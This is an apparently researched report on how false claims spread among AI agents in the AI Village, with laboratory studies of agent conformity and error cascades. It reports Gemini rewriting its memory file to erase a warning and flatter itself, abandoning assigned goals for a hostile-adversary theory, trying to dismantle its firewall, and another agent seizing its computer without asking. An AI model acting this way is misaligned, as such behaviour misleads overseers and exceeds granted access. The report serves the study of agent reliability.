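The observers treat the request as a refusal to take Binksmith's word for it, but it was also a sensible test, because a person using the same software could show whether the fault lay in the software or in how the agents used it. The bugs did not reappear, and the evidence pointed to operator error.

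Gemini 3 then rewrote the story in its memory file. In the new version, it had debunked the bugs itself through rigorous testing, and Binksmith did not appear. The conclusion that the bugs weren't real was correct, so an agent checking the file for false statements about the software would have found none. But the file no longer showed that Gemini 3 had believed in the bugs, or that someone had warned it about this kind of mistake. In later sessions, a reminder that it was likely to make false bug reports would have been more useful to Gemini 3 than the claim that it was good at exposing them.

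### From broken to hostile

In 2026, Gemini 2.5 began to think that somebody was breaking its computer on purpose. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system", and built a simulation so others could experience what this was like.

By mid-June, Gemini 2.5 Pro had largely abandoned its assigned goal of playing text adventure games. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a page that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the timeline, reports that Gemini documented "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times in one week. Gemini was also trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto there. It interpreted its trouble installing the software as a "Total System Lockdown".

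This theory was harder to disprove than the old one, because an adversary could choose when to attack, so a working button no longer counted against it. When Gemini searched the web for "iptables gui frontend", a graphical tool for controlling a Linux firewall, the search worked normally. Gemini treated the working connection as evidence that someone was blocking it, announcing that its "refined search query" had got past the blockade and that the adversary must be filtering by keyword.

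No published account describes another agent adopting the theory of an adversary. Some of the agents had changed since the winter, and they had their own games to play, so they may have paid less attention to Gemini's reports.

### The intervention of 22 June 2026

On 22 June, Day 447, Tekofsky gave the whole Village a new goal: "Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!" She told the agents to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real". She also gave them an address where they could view and control Gemini's computer, so they no longer had to rely on Gemini's description of its screen.

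Fifteen models joined the chat. Gemini 2.5 welcomed their help but wanted to use it to get through the supposed blockade. According to the AI Village staff, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini 2.5 might be wrong. Seconds later, Gemini 3.1 Pro took over the computer without asking. Gemini 2.5 then decided to dismantle its firewall, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it not to.

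The other agents responded to Gemini in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the language of therapy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told Gemini bluntly that the problem was in its head, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game. Opus 4.8 noticed that they were ganging up on Gemini and proposed that everybody wait. In *When LLMs give each other therapy*, Carrigan agrees with skeptics that the models learned this way of talking from their training data, but he argues that this explains how they expressed themselves and not why they did so.

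Gemini then proposed using Firestarter, a long-abandoned firewall tool, to prove its case. It also repeated a phrase it had used for weeks, "The watch is unbroken." GPT-5.2 was willing to observe but refused to touch the firewall. Opus 4.8 asked Gemini to leave Firestarter alone. Gemini agreed, reasoning that using it straight away would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative".

### What the network checks showed

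The agents, led by GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8, wanted Gemini to run two commands before it changed anything. One was curl, which requests a web page and prints the response without any clicking, so Gemini could not spoil the test by missing a button. The other was a simulated installation with apt-get, the program that installs software on many Linux computers.

GPT-5.4 found that Hyphanet's download page loaded normally. Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked incoming connections shown in Firestarter involved ports 21, 22 and 113, the numbered channels for file transfer, remote login and an old identification service. Firewalls commonly refuse such connections, and doing so does not stop a computer from downloading anything. The timeline's mention of connections shown in Firestarter seems to conflict with the staff's account that the agents talked Gemini out of using it, though Gemini may have opened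 it anyway.

The curl request and the simulated installation both succeeded. Gemini wrote that this "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis" and that it was "formally retracting" its hostile adversary framework. The curl result was the better evidence, because a simulated apt-get installation works from lists already stored on the computer and downloads no software, so it could have succeeded without a connection. Gemini got stronger evidence soon afterwards, when it installed real software and downloaded Hyphanet at 8.33 megabytes a second. By 17:36 its Hyphanet program was running and had connected to two other computers.

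Gemini may have been persuaded by the evidence or given in to a unanimous group. The published record doesn't show which. The timeline's summary suggests that everything followed once somebody asked whether curl worked, but Gemini could have said that a successful curl request had slipped past the filter, as it had said about a successful search. This time, the other agents had told it beforehand what the test would mean, and none of them supported the theory.

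The accounts also differ on how long this took. The staff say Gemini changed its mind in nine minutes, but the timeline lists Tekofsky's message at 16:00 and the network checks in an entry that begins at 17:04. The nine minutes may cover only the central exchange. The timeline's total of about three hours includes the installation and publishing that followed.

That afternoon, several agents typed into Gemini's terminal at once and garbled its commands, and GPT-5.2 apologized for its stray keystrokes. Others really were interfering with Gemini's computer, but neither account says that Gemini went back to the adversary theory. It used Hyphanet to publish "A New Doctrine", which documented the retraction. When DeepSeek-V3.2 offered to write Gemini a manifesto about "The Unbroken Watch", Sonnet 4.6 objected.

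### What came back

The AI Village staff report that Gemini's memory file still contained the correction a week later. Gemini had started accepting the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them. It still misclicked, and it now blamed its failures on bugs instead of an adversary, which is roughly what it had believed in 2025.

AI Digest's machine-written profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (November 2026 copy) says that the retraction "didn't hold for long". It gives no date or example of the adversary theory returning, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the staff. The closest it comes to describing a relapse is an episode from that summer or autumn, when Gemini was writing fiction and announced that there was an "unauthorized" fake serial. The serial turned out to be Gemini's own work, and Gemini withdrew the accusation.

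Its later mistakes look more like the old bug reports. In November it twice raised a false alarm that all its code repositories had vanished, after misreading a list. It also reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed. The profile adds that Gemini did have real trouble with text input and browsers, so some of its complaints were justified.

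### A case of compounding misalignment?

In the summer of 2026, AI Digest published a guest post whose title calls Gemini 2.5 Pro a natural case study of "compounding misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI system acts against what its developers or users want. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* seems to refer to this post when it says that deeper analysis found that despair pushed Gemini into misalignment. It suggests that Gemini has such trouble with tasks of any difficulty that being a persistent agent is an impossible task for it.

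The published record supports the word "compounding" well. Gemini's notes about errors made it expect more errors, and it went from complaining about a broken environment in 2025 to complaining about an intelligent enemy in 2026. But the growth was not steady. Gemini gave up much of its theory in December and again in June, and the faults it reported in November 2026 were ordinary and soon taken back.

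"Misalignment" describes Gemini's behavior less well. Gemini neglected its assigned goals for weeks and tried to take down a firewall, which could have exposed its computer to real attacks. But it announced its plans in the chat, asked for help and held off when the others objected. It seems to have acted on a false belief about its situation, and there is no sign that it wanted to work against the staff.

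The part about despair is the hardest to support. Gemini's gloomy language and its neglect of its goals could both result from a memory file full of reported failures, without one causing the other. Researchers could test this by giving the same list of past errors to fresh copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, written in Gemini's dramatic style for half the copies and in neutral language for the other half. If only the copies given the dramatic version abandoned their tasks, the tone of the notes would matter as well as the errors.

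## Why did other agents accept and repeat false claims?

Most false claims in the Village spread by the same route. An agent stated something in the chat, and another agent believed it and acted on it. That action left a file or message that looked like evidence. Several agents then recorded the claim without its source, and in later sessions they read it as settled fact. Each step can be sensible on its own, so agents rarely had an obvious moment to stop.

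### From a chat message to a settled fact

A false chat message looks just like a true one. When o3 told its colleagues about a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, it wrote what an agent with a real list would have written.

Trusting other agents' reports is usually a good policy, because an agent that checked every report before acting would get little done. But this trust can override what an agent already knows, as when Claude Opus 4.5 doubted its own blog comment.

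When an agent acts on a false claim, it can create something real that seems to support the claim, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empty mailing-list file. Agents then record the claim in their memory files, often without its source. An entry such as "o3 says there is a list, but I haven't seen it" would have recorded where the claim about the contact list came from.

In the next session, the agent relies almost entirely on its notes. Kozobarich quotes DeepSeek-V3.2 as saying, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have believed its notes about interface errors in this way. If an agent posts a belief from its notes in the chat, the sequence starts again, and this time the claim seems to come from a second source.

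Some false claims, such as o3's claims about its phone and the vote, failed at the second step because another agent could check them against something it knew or could easily look up. The contact list was harder to disprove because a failed search could also mean that the file was somewhere else.

### False group memories in the laboratory

Many people remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. Shared false memories like this are known as the Mandela effect. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An et al., 2026) tested whether the effect could be produced in 13 language models, using 4,838 multiple-choice questions on history, common misconceptions, general knowledge and specialist subjects.

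Each model first answered a question alone. It then saw the question again with messages from several supposed colleagues, all arguing for the same wrong answer. When the question was how many tails humans have, the colleagues used embryology to argue that the answer was three.

In one version of the experiment, the colleagues had no particular roles. In another, five colleagues followed a script. One proposed the wrong answer, and the others supplied invented details, agreed, endorsed it as an expert, or expressed doubt before giving in. The model answered either immediately or after an extra step, in which it summarized its thinking and answered again using only the summary.

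The researchers measured how many of each model's correct answers became wrong. The table gives their results for five of the models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have also been agents in the Village.

| Model | Colleagues without roles, immediate answer | Colleagues without roles, answer from a summary | Colleagues with roles, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% | 35% |
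| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 99% |

The table leaves out the version that combined roles with a summary because its published figures contradict each other. Xu and colleagues report that only 1.67% of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong in that version, but also that its errors rose from 17.63% of all questions to 39.33%. If only 1.67% of correct answers had become wrong, errors could have risen to about 19% at most.

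The experiment shows that language models will give up a correct answer because other agents prefer a wrong one. Believing a false claim was usually easier for the Village agents. For example, they had no earlier knowledge of whether o3 had a mailing list, so they didn't have to give up a correct answer to believe that it did. But in the experiment, the other agents were unanimous and had been told to mislead, and the models couldn't look anything up. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often Village agents believe each other.

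### Agreeableness

AI Digest attributes the spread of the contact list to "sycophantic agreement", a model's tendency to go along with whoever it is talking to, even when they are wrong.

The agents' habits fit this explanation. They agreed to nearly all of o3's requests and praised each other's ideas just as readily. Kozobarich describes a session in which they discussed how to use a tool for asking humans to carry out physical tasks. Opus 4 suggested an artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added buried time capsules around the world, environmental sensors, an analytics dashboard and a launch across 24 time zones. They called each other's additions "brilliant" and "highly creative".

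That session shows how readily the agents build on a colleague's idea when the facts aren't in dispute, since nobody in it had to believe a false statement. The agents were also brainstorming, and people build on each other's ideas in much the same way when they brainstorm.

But agreeableness alone can't explain the contact list. Agents that went along with whoever spoke to them would also have believed the visitors who denied that the list existed. The agents may have a narrower habit than general sycophancy, either agreeing more readily with colleagues than with strangers or accepting whichever claim they hear first.

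Xu and colleagues tested a remedy that supports the idea that models defer to others even when they know better. They told GPT-4o to work out its own answer before considering the group's, and to treat the others' claims as unverified. When the other agents had no roles, the share of correct answers GPT-4o abandoned fell from 46.0% to 17.8%. A second remedy, which told it to look for signs of coordinated persuasion, lowered the share to 26.5%. Neither instruction gave GPT-4o any new facts about the question. But a Village agent that followed the first instruction would often have no answer of its own, because its training contains nothing about o3's contacts.

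### Loss of doubt in summaries

Kozobarich gives more weight to the doubts that agents leave out when they condense their notes. This explains how a claim comes to seem certain over several days better than it explains why a colleague believes it in the first place. The other agents received o3's contact list as fact, so their summaries had no doubt to omit. Opus 4.5 distrusted its own comment so soon that a consolidation is unlikely to be the cause. When Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about Heifer, its notes still contained the rejection that contradicted its emails.

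Xu et al.'s results also seem at first to count against this explanation. With colleagues who had no roles, all of the 13 models except Llama 3.1 8B abandoned fewer correct answers when they answered from a summary. Xu et al. attribute this to "memory decay", meaning that the false belief fades when the model has to recall it.

Another possible explanation is that the models improved because writing the summary gave them a chance to think. In the immediate test, the model was told to give only its answer, but in the summary it could write out its reasoning. In the example about tails, the model wrote in its summary that the talk of three tail segments seemed speculative and concluded that humans have none. The next prompt then contained the correct answer and reasons to believe it.

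That would make the result less relevant to the Village. A Village memory file covers days of work and may be consolidated many times, and the agent could drop a qualification each time. The experiment tested only one summary of one question. It shows that summarizing can help a model reject a false claim, but not whether a doubt survives repeated summarizing.

### Agreement mistaken for confirmation

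Kozobarich writes that in the Village "consensus has gravity", meaning that when several agents reach the same interpretation, their agreement begins to feel like evidence. Agreement often should count as evidence, but only if the agents reached their views separately.

Suppose an agent thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a colleague is four times as likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the odds that the claim is true to 4 to 1. Four independent reports raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1. If three of the four colleagues are only repeating the first, the odds are still 4 to 1. An agent that doesn't know who copied whom can't tell how much the four reports should raise the odds.

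Agents in another project made a similar mistake about identity. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing and attacking a small group of AI agents. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had memory files, email and Discord accounts. According to Kozobarich's summary of one case, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have compromised, and then treated their agreement as a second check.

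Two bank clerks would make the same mistake if each verified a caller by ringing back the number the caller gave. The agents happened to reach the right conclusion, so the case shows a weak method of checking rather than the spread of a false belief. The incident also comes from an exploratory study with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often agents reason this way.

Xu et al. tested groups of different sizes. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single colleague without a special role overturned about 37% of correct answers. Seven colleagues overturned about 56%, and adding more made little difference. Agreement among colleagues increased the effect, but roughly two-thirds of it occurred with one colleague, when there was no group agreement to mistake for confirmation.

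With scripted roles, agreement was most convincing when it came from six colleagues and less convincing when it came from more. In groups of nine or more, the models made fewer mistakes than they did alone. The researchers suspect that such a large, well-coordinated group looked like a conspiracy and made the models more careful, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

### Confident and technical language

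Technical language, such as o3's file hashes or Gemini's names for its bugs, may persuade an agent that the speaker has investigated the matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 worked out a string of E's and G's to support its claim that GPT-5's code contained a hidden message, and its colleagues voted with it.

The experiments with scripted roles offer some evidence that an expert tone makes false claims more persuasive. One role was an expert who used professional terminology, and nine of the 13 models abandoned more correct answers under the script than they did with ordinary colleagues. The share Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned more than doubled. But the script also added invented details, an explicit show of agreement and a role that switched to the false answer, so the expert's tone may explain much of the effect or very little.

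Confidence had mixed results in the Village, since o3's insistence about its phone didn't convince the other agents. Confidence seems to help most when other agents can't check the claim against their own experience. In the case of the contact list, the hashes probably mattered less than o3's instruction to look for the file, which led Sonnet to create one.

### How to tell the causes apart

The four explanations could all be partly right, and they apply at different points. An agent may accept a claim because it is agreeable, become more confident in it when others repeat it, and forget its doubts when it updates its notes. But the explanations would lead to different results if an experiment gave fresh copies of the agents the same false claim and changed one condition at a time.

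| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Ask for the agent's view in private as well as in the chat | It doubts the claim in private but goes along with it in the chat |
| Lost doubt | Mark the claim "not checked", then test the agent before and after consolidation | The mark disappears and the agent becomes more certain |
| Agreement taken as confirmation | Vary how many colleagues repeat the claim, and tell some agents that all of them heard it from the same source | Certainty grows with the number of colleagues, but much less among agents who know about the common source |
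| Confident or technical language | State the claim in plain words or with invented hashes and technical names | The technical version convinces more agents |

Researchers could start by checking the reasoning summaries in the Village dataset for agents that privately doubted the contact list while helping to search for it. Frequent doubts would suggest that the agents went along with o3 to be agreeable. If there were none, the agents probably believed o3, although a summary can omit a doubt.

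The evidence best supports the explanation that agents first accepted false claims because they trusted each other readily and the claims were hard to check. In laboratory experiments, a single colleague can make an agent abandon many correct answers, and the Village claims that failed early were ones that somebody could easily check. Agreement and memory better explain why agents later became more confident in their beliefs. The evidence that technical language made claims more convincing is the weakest, because nobody has tested its effect separately from that of the claims themselves.

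### Errors that change form

A claim can also become harder to check because each agent turns it into something else. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports.

The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the next calculated changes and ratios, another turned the results into prose, and the last reviewed the report. Each later agent saw only the text from the agent before it. The researchers planted 346 errors in the extracted figures, mostly by raising or lowering an amount by 15% to 40%.

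In one example about Boeing's costs, the first agent passes on a figure of $71.2 billion when the correct one is $63.1 billion. The second agent uses it to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the third attributes the increase to supply-chain disruptions. The reviewer, with no access to the filing, approves the analysis because it is internally consistent. A reader who doubts the explanation has to work back through the percentage to find the wrong figure.

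To measure this, the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage, without giving it the correct figures. It caught 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output, 60.4% after the calculations, 53.2% in the prose and 50.9% after the review. An automatic comparison with reference figures caught 91.9% of the errors at the start and 67.1% at the end. In the final reports, 23.7% of the errors were missed by both methods.

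Plausible errors were the hardest to find. In a test of four other models on the first agent's output, the best caught 98% of the altered percentages but only about 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A model can often detect an absurd growth rate, but it can't detect a false figure for a large company's costs if the figure is reasonable. The same goes for a mailing list of 93 people, which is about the size one would expect for an event with 100 guests.

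Singh and Pawar then ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared early and late checking. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived. An automatic check after every agent reduced this to 16.2%, while a check only at the end left 58.4%. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method.

Early checks clearly helped, but this comparison exaggerates their advantage over a final check. The final check could identify errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced how many survived. The early checks passed corrections to the next agent. A fairer comparison would have used a final check that could send a report back for revision.

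The paper's most striking figure, an 89.3% chance that an error escapes the third check, also needs to be read carefully. Singh and Pawar seem to have calculated it from all 346 errors, but earlier checks and rewriting had already removed all but 24.6% of them. The third check caught 10.7% of the original errors, which is more than 40% of those still in the text.

Their advice to check a fact before an agent turns it into something else is still sensible. For agents with lasting memory, they also recommend a check before anything enters the memory file, but they did not test this. In the Village, such a check might have stopped other agents from turning Claude Sonnet 4.5's reading of Heifer's rejection into claims of customers, endorsements and worldwide use.

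### When a chain of agents reduces errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The researchers ran 500 chains of models, half with two models and half with three, on ten subjects including photosynthesis, vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version.

The researchers broke every answer into separate factual claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on reference facts and a language model's judgment. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next, and classed 35.2% as corrected and 19.4% as weakened. Another 21.3% were hallucinations that stayed the same, and 7.3% were hallucinations that got worse.

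The hallucination score improved partly because the next model deleted 11.4% of the claims. The model also wrongly changed or removed another 3.8% that had been correct, and average factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The order of the models probably explains another part of the fall in the score. Llama 3 70B's average score over all its answers matches the final score in the three-model chains to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average matches the average of all the first answers. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have always gone first, and Llama always last, in the longer chains. If so, the score fell partly because the chains switched to a model that scored better.

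In a separate test, the researchers changed the order in which the models wrote. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it wrote last, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. Reading two earlier answers seems to have helped it, but this decrease was only a little over half the drop in the main experiment.

### Why the two results differ

Agents in the two studies had very different chances to notice an error. Jamshidi and colleagues' models always had the original question, and their training had covered photosynthesis and vaccines, so a model that read a false statement about chloroplasts could draw on its own knowledge. Singh and Pawar's later agents had no filing to consult and were unlikely to know the exact figure.

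The agents also had different jobs. One group rewrote an answer to the same question, which invites a model to reconsider what it has read. The other used figures to produce something new, and questioning every number wasn't part of that job. The errors differed too. Singh and Pawar planted plausible ones, while Jamshidi and colleagues studied mistakes the models had made themselves.

The studies also measured different things. An average score can fall while some individual errors survive. Most of the errors Singh and Pawar planted survived without checks, but nearly 40% disappeared. The results therefore conflict less than the word "snowball" suggests. A direct test would plant the same errors in both kinds of chain and let half the agents see the original source.

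The Village has features of both setups. Its agents come from several developers and can read one another's messages, as in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains. But the false claims that spread were mostly about private matters, such as what a colleague had done, which emails it had received or what had happened on its screen. No model could know these things from its training, so mixing models from different developers offers little protection. For example, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all believed the contact list.

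This suggests that Village agents are more likely to correct false statements about public facts than false statements about each other's work. Claude Opus 4.6's discovery that it had invented two tennis titles is a small example. One case proves little, particularly since writers tend to report the errors that caused trouble. A researcher could sort a sample of false chat messages into claims about public facts and claims about agents' work, then compare how many agents repeated each kind.

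### The same chat also spreads useful information

The agents' readiness to believe each other also has benefits. During the games competition of August 2025, agents announced in the chat which games were going well, and others switched to them. Tekofsky reports that the agents that copied these choices got higher total scores than they would have alone. When the staff reran the competition without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had found.

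She doesn't give the number of runs, the scores or the models, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The comparison still helps isolate the role of the chat, because the copying stopped when the staff removed the sharing. No published account describes a similar rerun of the contact-list goal.

Copying another agent's choice of game was also safer than copying its beliefs. An agent that followed a bad tip could soon see from its own score that the game was going badly and try another, whereas searching for o3's list gave no such clear result.

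Sharing information may not help the group much overall. Tekofsky writes that in the few experiments where a single agent pursued a Village goal, it was typically about as effective as the whole Village. Bad information may offset some of the benefit of good information, though agents working together also lose time in other ways, such as duplicating work.

Making agents distrust their colleagues would therefore do some harm. After Xu et al. trained a Llama model on examples of resisting false claims, the share of correct answers it abandoned under pressure from colleagues with scripted roles fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when its colleagues were right, the model rejected their help so stubbornly that 38.5% of its correct answers became wrong. Training on a mixture of false claims to resist and good advice to accept worked better. The model then abandoned 21.5% of its correct answers when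 its colleagues were wrong and only 1.1% when they were right.

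## How long did the errors last, and what exposed them?

The shortest-lived errors in the Village lasted about an hour, and the longest-lasting one kept recurring for more than a year. A claim could stay in memory files, shared documents or AI Digest's website after the agents had stopped believing it, so the table lists belief and record separately. "Unknown" means no published account gives the answer.

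| False claim | First agent | Other agents affected | How long agents believed it | What exposed it | What stayed in memory or in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of 93 contacts existed | o3 | Three | Four working days of searching, perhaps nine in all | Probably a staff message, after visitors had failed | Substitute lists; unknown how long the memory entries lasted |
| A public vote had favored o3 | o3 | None known | Unknown | Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the count | Unknown |
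| A complete draft of *Resonance* existed | o4-mini | None known | Less than a day | Staff | o4-mini's last notes mention only fragments |
| Claude Opus 4 had finished 50 tests | Claude Opus 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Staff review | AI Digest's machine-written pages repeat it |
| Heifer had endorsed the screener | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Four | About two days of emails; end unknown | Staff, by unknown means | Emails to charities; part of the claim on the timeline |
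| Claude Opus 4.5 had never answered a reader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5; others unknown | 67 minutes | A reader's comment | Probably AI Digest's profile, a year later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not confessed to being a saboteur | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several | At least until the end of the day | Chat logs, which did not convince the group | Unknown |
| Somebody had impersonated Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | At least two | Unknown | An outside author's study of the recordings | A draft post by three agents |
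| Bugs in the Village's systems caused Gemini's failures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several Claude models | Five months, then repeated relapses | Staff | New bug reports as late as November 2026 |
| An adversary was attacking Gemini's computer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None known | Weeks at least | Network tests that other agents proposed | A published retraction |
| Only administrators could turn on GitHub Pages | Unknown | Most of the group | Unknown | A staff comment and a direct test | 18 handbook files, until an agent corrected them |
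| An agent called Claude Code had invented a technical fault | Unknown | Unknown | At least overnight | Staff | One agent's memory file |

The GitHub Pages case shows most clearly what it takes to clean up a record. GitHub Pages turns a code repository into a public website, and the agents believed that only the administrators of their GitHub organization could switch it on. According to AI Digest's timeline, Claude Opus 4.6 discovered on Day 324 (19 February 2026) that whoever created a repository could do it too. Binksmith confirmed this in a comment, and Opus 4.6 immediately published the agents' 16,500-line handbook. It then spent several hours removing the mistake from 18 of the handbook's files, including a crisis playbook that listed the "Admin Block" as ongoing.

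### Which checks worked

Agents exposed errors quickly when they could check the original source and it was simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, only had to read a vote count. Web pages and emails were easier to misread. Claude Opus 4.5 misread its own blog page, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread Heifer's rejection email.

Direct tests worked well for claims about software. A published site disproved the GitHub Pages belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up its adversary theory, at least for a while, after a command fetched a web page. But a test only helps if the agents act on the result. In the first week of September 2025, AI Digest reports, the agents neglected a debate tournament to document supposed bugs, although Binksmith repeatedly told them to get on with the debates. They could not reproduce 48% of the bugs. Some of the other 52% may also have been mistakes, since two agents that misuse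 a button in the same way will both see it fail.

At the end of that month, the agents spent a week giving each other therapy. o3 named "over-diagnose 'external bugs'" as one of its faults and asked its colleagues to check whether anyone else could reproduce its problems. This was a good test, and the agents knew why they needed it, but they did not make a habit of using it. A week later, according to the timeline, they were again blaming the platform for what were mostly their own mistakes.

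Checks by other agents had mixed results. o3 correctly debunked a discount in Claude Opus 4's shop, but Sonnet 4.5 convinced Opus 4.5 that a true memory was false, and Opus 4.6's timestamped logs did not settle the argument over Sonnet 4.5's confession. A second agent helps if it looks at better evidence than the first, but it can do harm if it looks in the wrong place and sounds confident.

Visitors repeatedly told the agents that the 93 contacts did not exist, but the agents kept searching. Ashika, the reader who corrected Opus 4.5 in November, had more success because both answers were on the page. The visitors had nothing to show the agents because the file did not exist.

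The outside author floomf2653 also had evidence, and wrote the account of the supposed impersonation partly to help the agents understand what had happened. No published account shows whether Opus 4.5 or GLM-5.2 read it.

Binksmith's message about the contact list probably succeeded where the visitors had failed. He had more authority than a stranger in the chat, and he also explained how the false memory had got into all four files. The record doesn't show which mattered more. However, the staff can correct only the errors they hear about. Binksmith learned about the contact list because somebody told him, and he writes that the agents produce so much that there is "a great deal we ourselves don't dig into or notice".

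### The missing sheet that did exist

Kozobarich writes that the agents usually accept corrections from people readily. In one incident, however, they hallucinated a document, spent a day looking for it, and decided that the people who told them it did not exist were gaslighting them. She points out that the agents' logs of the search and their discussions proved only that they had searched.

This resembles the story of the 93 contacts but is almost certainly a different event. The search for the contacts lasted four days and ended when the agents accepted that there was no list. Tekofsky also describes a dispute over the Environment Matrix Sheet, in which the agents accused the staff of gaslighting, and she says explicitly that it was not about the contact list. The sheet held data for the Global Data Mosaic, the agents' plan to send people around the world on a scavenger hunt. The agents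 could not find the sheet and asked the staff for help. The staff could not find it either and assumed the agents had made it up.

They had not. o3 had created the sheet and forgotten to name it.

Kozobarich and Tekofsky are probably describing the same dispute, since their accounts are similar, but no source confirms it. If so, they disagree about whether the document was real. Tekofsky is the better witness because she wrote within a few weeks of the project, which the timeline places in a holiday from 13 to 15 August 2025, and was admitting her own team's mistake. In that case, the episode is a poor example of agents clinging to a hallucination, because they were right about the sheet. They did misjudge the staff, who had made an honest mistake.

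"Given their track record, we should have been right," Tekofsky writes. The staff had good reason to be suspicious, since the agents had recently spent days looking for a file that o3 invented. But a poor track record only makes a claim less likely, and a failed search is weak evidence against an untitled file. Searching by title would have missed it, but sorting the agents' files by date or searching their contents might have found it.

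o3 may have gone on looking for some time. AI Digest's profile describes it scrolling through old versions of a spreadsheet over dozens of sessions that August, trying to find a link from 15 August. One of its progress reports mentions "Environment Matrix" among the search terms. The timeline says that o3 spent the whole games week, 18 to 22 August, searching for a spreadsheet. At three hours a day, that is 15 hours, nearly twice what the contact list cost each agent. If o3 was after the same sheet, the real file wasted more of its time than the invented one.

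The dispute also led to a dubious lesson in a Village history written by a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5. The history, which Kozobarich quotes, calls the incident "a formative moment" and says the agents chose to "trust their collective experience over official pronouncements." Opus 4.5 did not exist in August 2025, so if the incident is the one Tekofsky describes, its account came only from records. An agent that followed this lesson might reject the staff's next denial even if it was correct. No published account shows an agent citing the history to reject a denial.

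### The vote that stood

The second copy of Opus 4.5 was itself on the losing side of a dispute over evidence. It ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, because the staff wanted to know whether the Village's own software was holding the models back. The other agents called it Claude Code too. During the role-playing game with hidden saboteurs in March 2026, it ran an automatic scanner that searched new code for references to eggs.

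During the game, Claude Code had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. The next day, a staff member explained that the failure had been real. According to Kozobarich, the only source for the incident, the agents acknowledged this but decided to let their vote stand. One of them later recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

The decision looks less stubborn in light of the game's rules. Tekofsky explained in the kickoff message that an expelled agent had to leave only until the end of the day, and Claude Code was due to return anyway by the time the staff spoke up. The agents may have meant only that they would not reopen a vote they had held properly on the evidence they had. Kozobarich does not report that they kept Claude Code out for another day.

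The memory entry is harder to excuse. It accused Claude Code of dishonesty, and the staff had said the opposite. If the agent wrote the entry after hearing the explanation, it rejected or misunderstood the correction. If it wrote the entry earlier, it failed to update it. The order is unclear from Kozobarich's "later". The entry could also do more lasting damage than a one-day expulsion, because the agent would read it again whenever Claude Code reported a fault.

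Voting gave the agents little chance to investigate. Four agents could start a meeting, and the group then had five minutes to discuss the suspects and vote. Nothing required them to ask the staff whether a fault was real. The agents had also treated a malfunction as a sign of guilt before. Tekofsky writes that they began to suspect GPT-5, the innocent agent they expelled on the second day, because technical problems had made it unusually quiet.

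### Why one correction may not be enough

After a false claim is corrected in the chat, each agent still has to remove it from its own memory file. As an example with invented numbers, suppose four agents have recorded the same false claim, and each has a 70% chance of removing it after a correction, independently of the others. The chance that all four remove it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. On average, 1.2 files still contain the claim, and one is enough for an agent to post it in the chat again the next morning.

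If a second correction also has a 70% chance of working on each file that the first one missed, each file has a 91% chance of being clean, and the chance that all four are clean rises to about 69%. A third correction raises it to about 90%. In a group of 27 agents, a single correction would clean every file only about once in 15,000 tries.

The agents read the same message, and a clear explanation would tend to work on all of them, so their corrections would not be fully independent. If the corrections always succeeded or failed together, all four files would be clean 70% of the time. The true figure would probably be between 24% and 70%. Nobody has published the share of agents that update their files after a correction, but AI Digest's dataset contains the memory entries needed to measure it.

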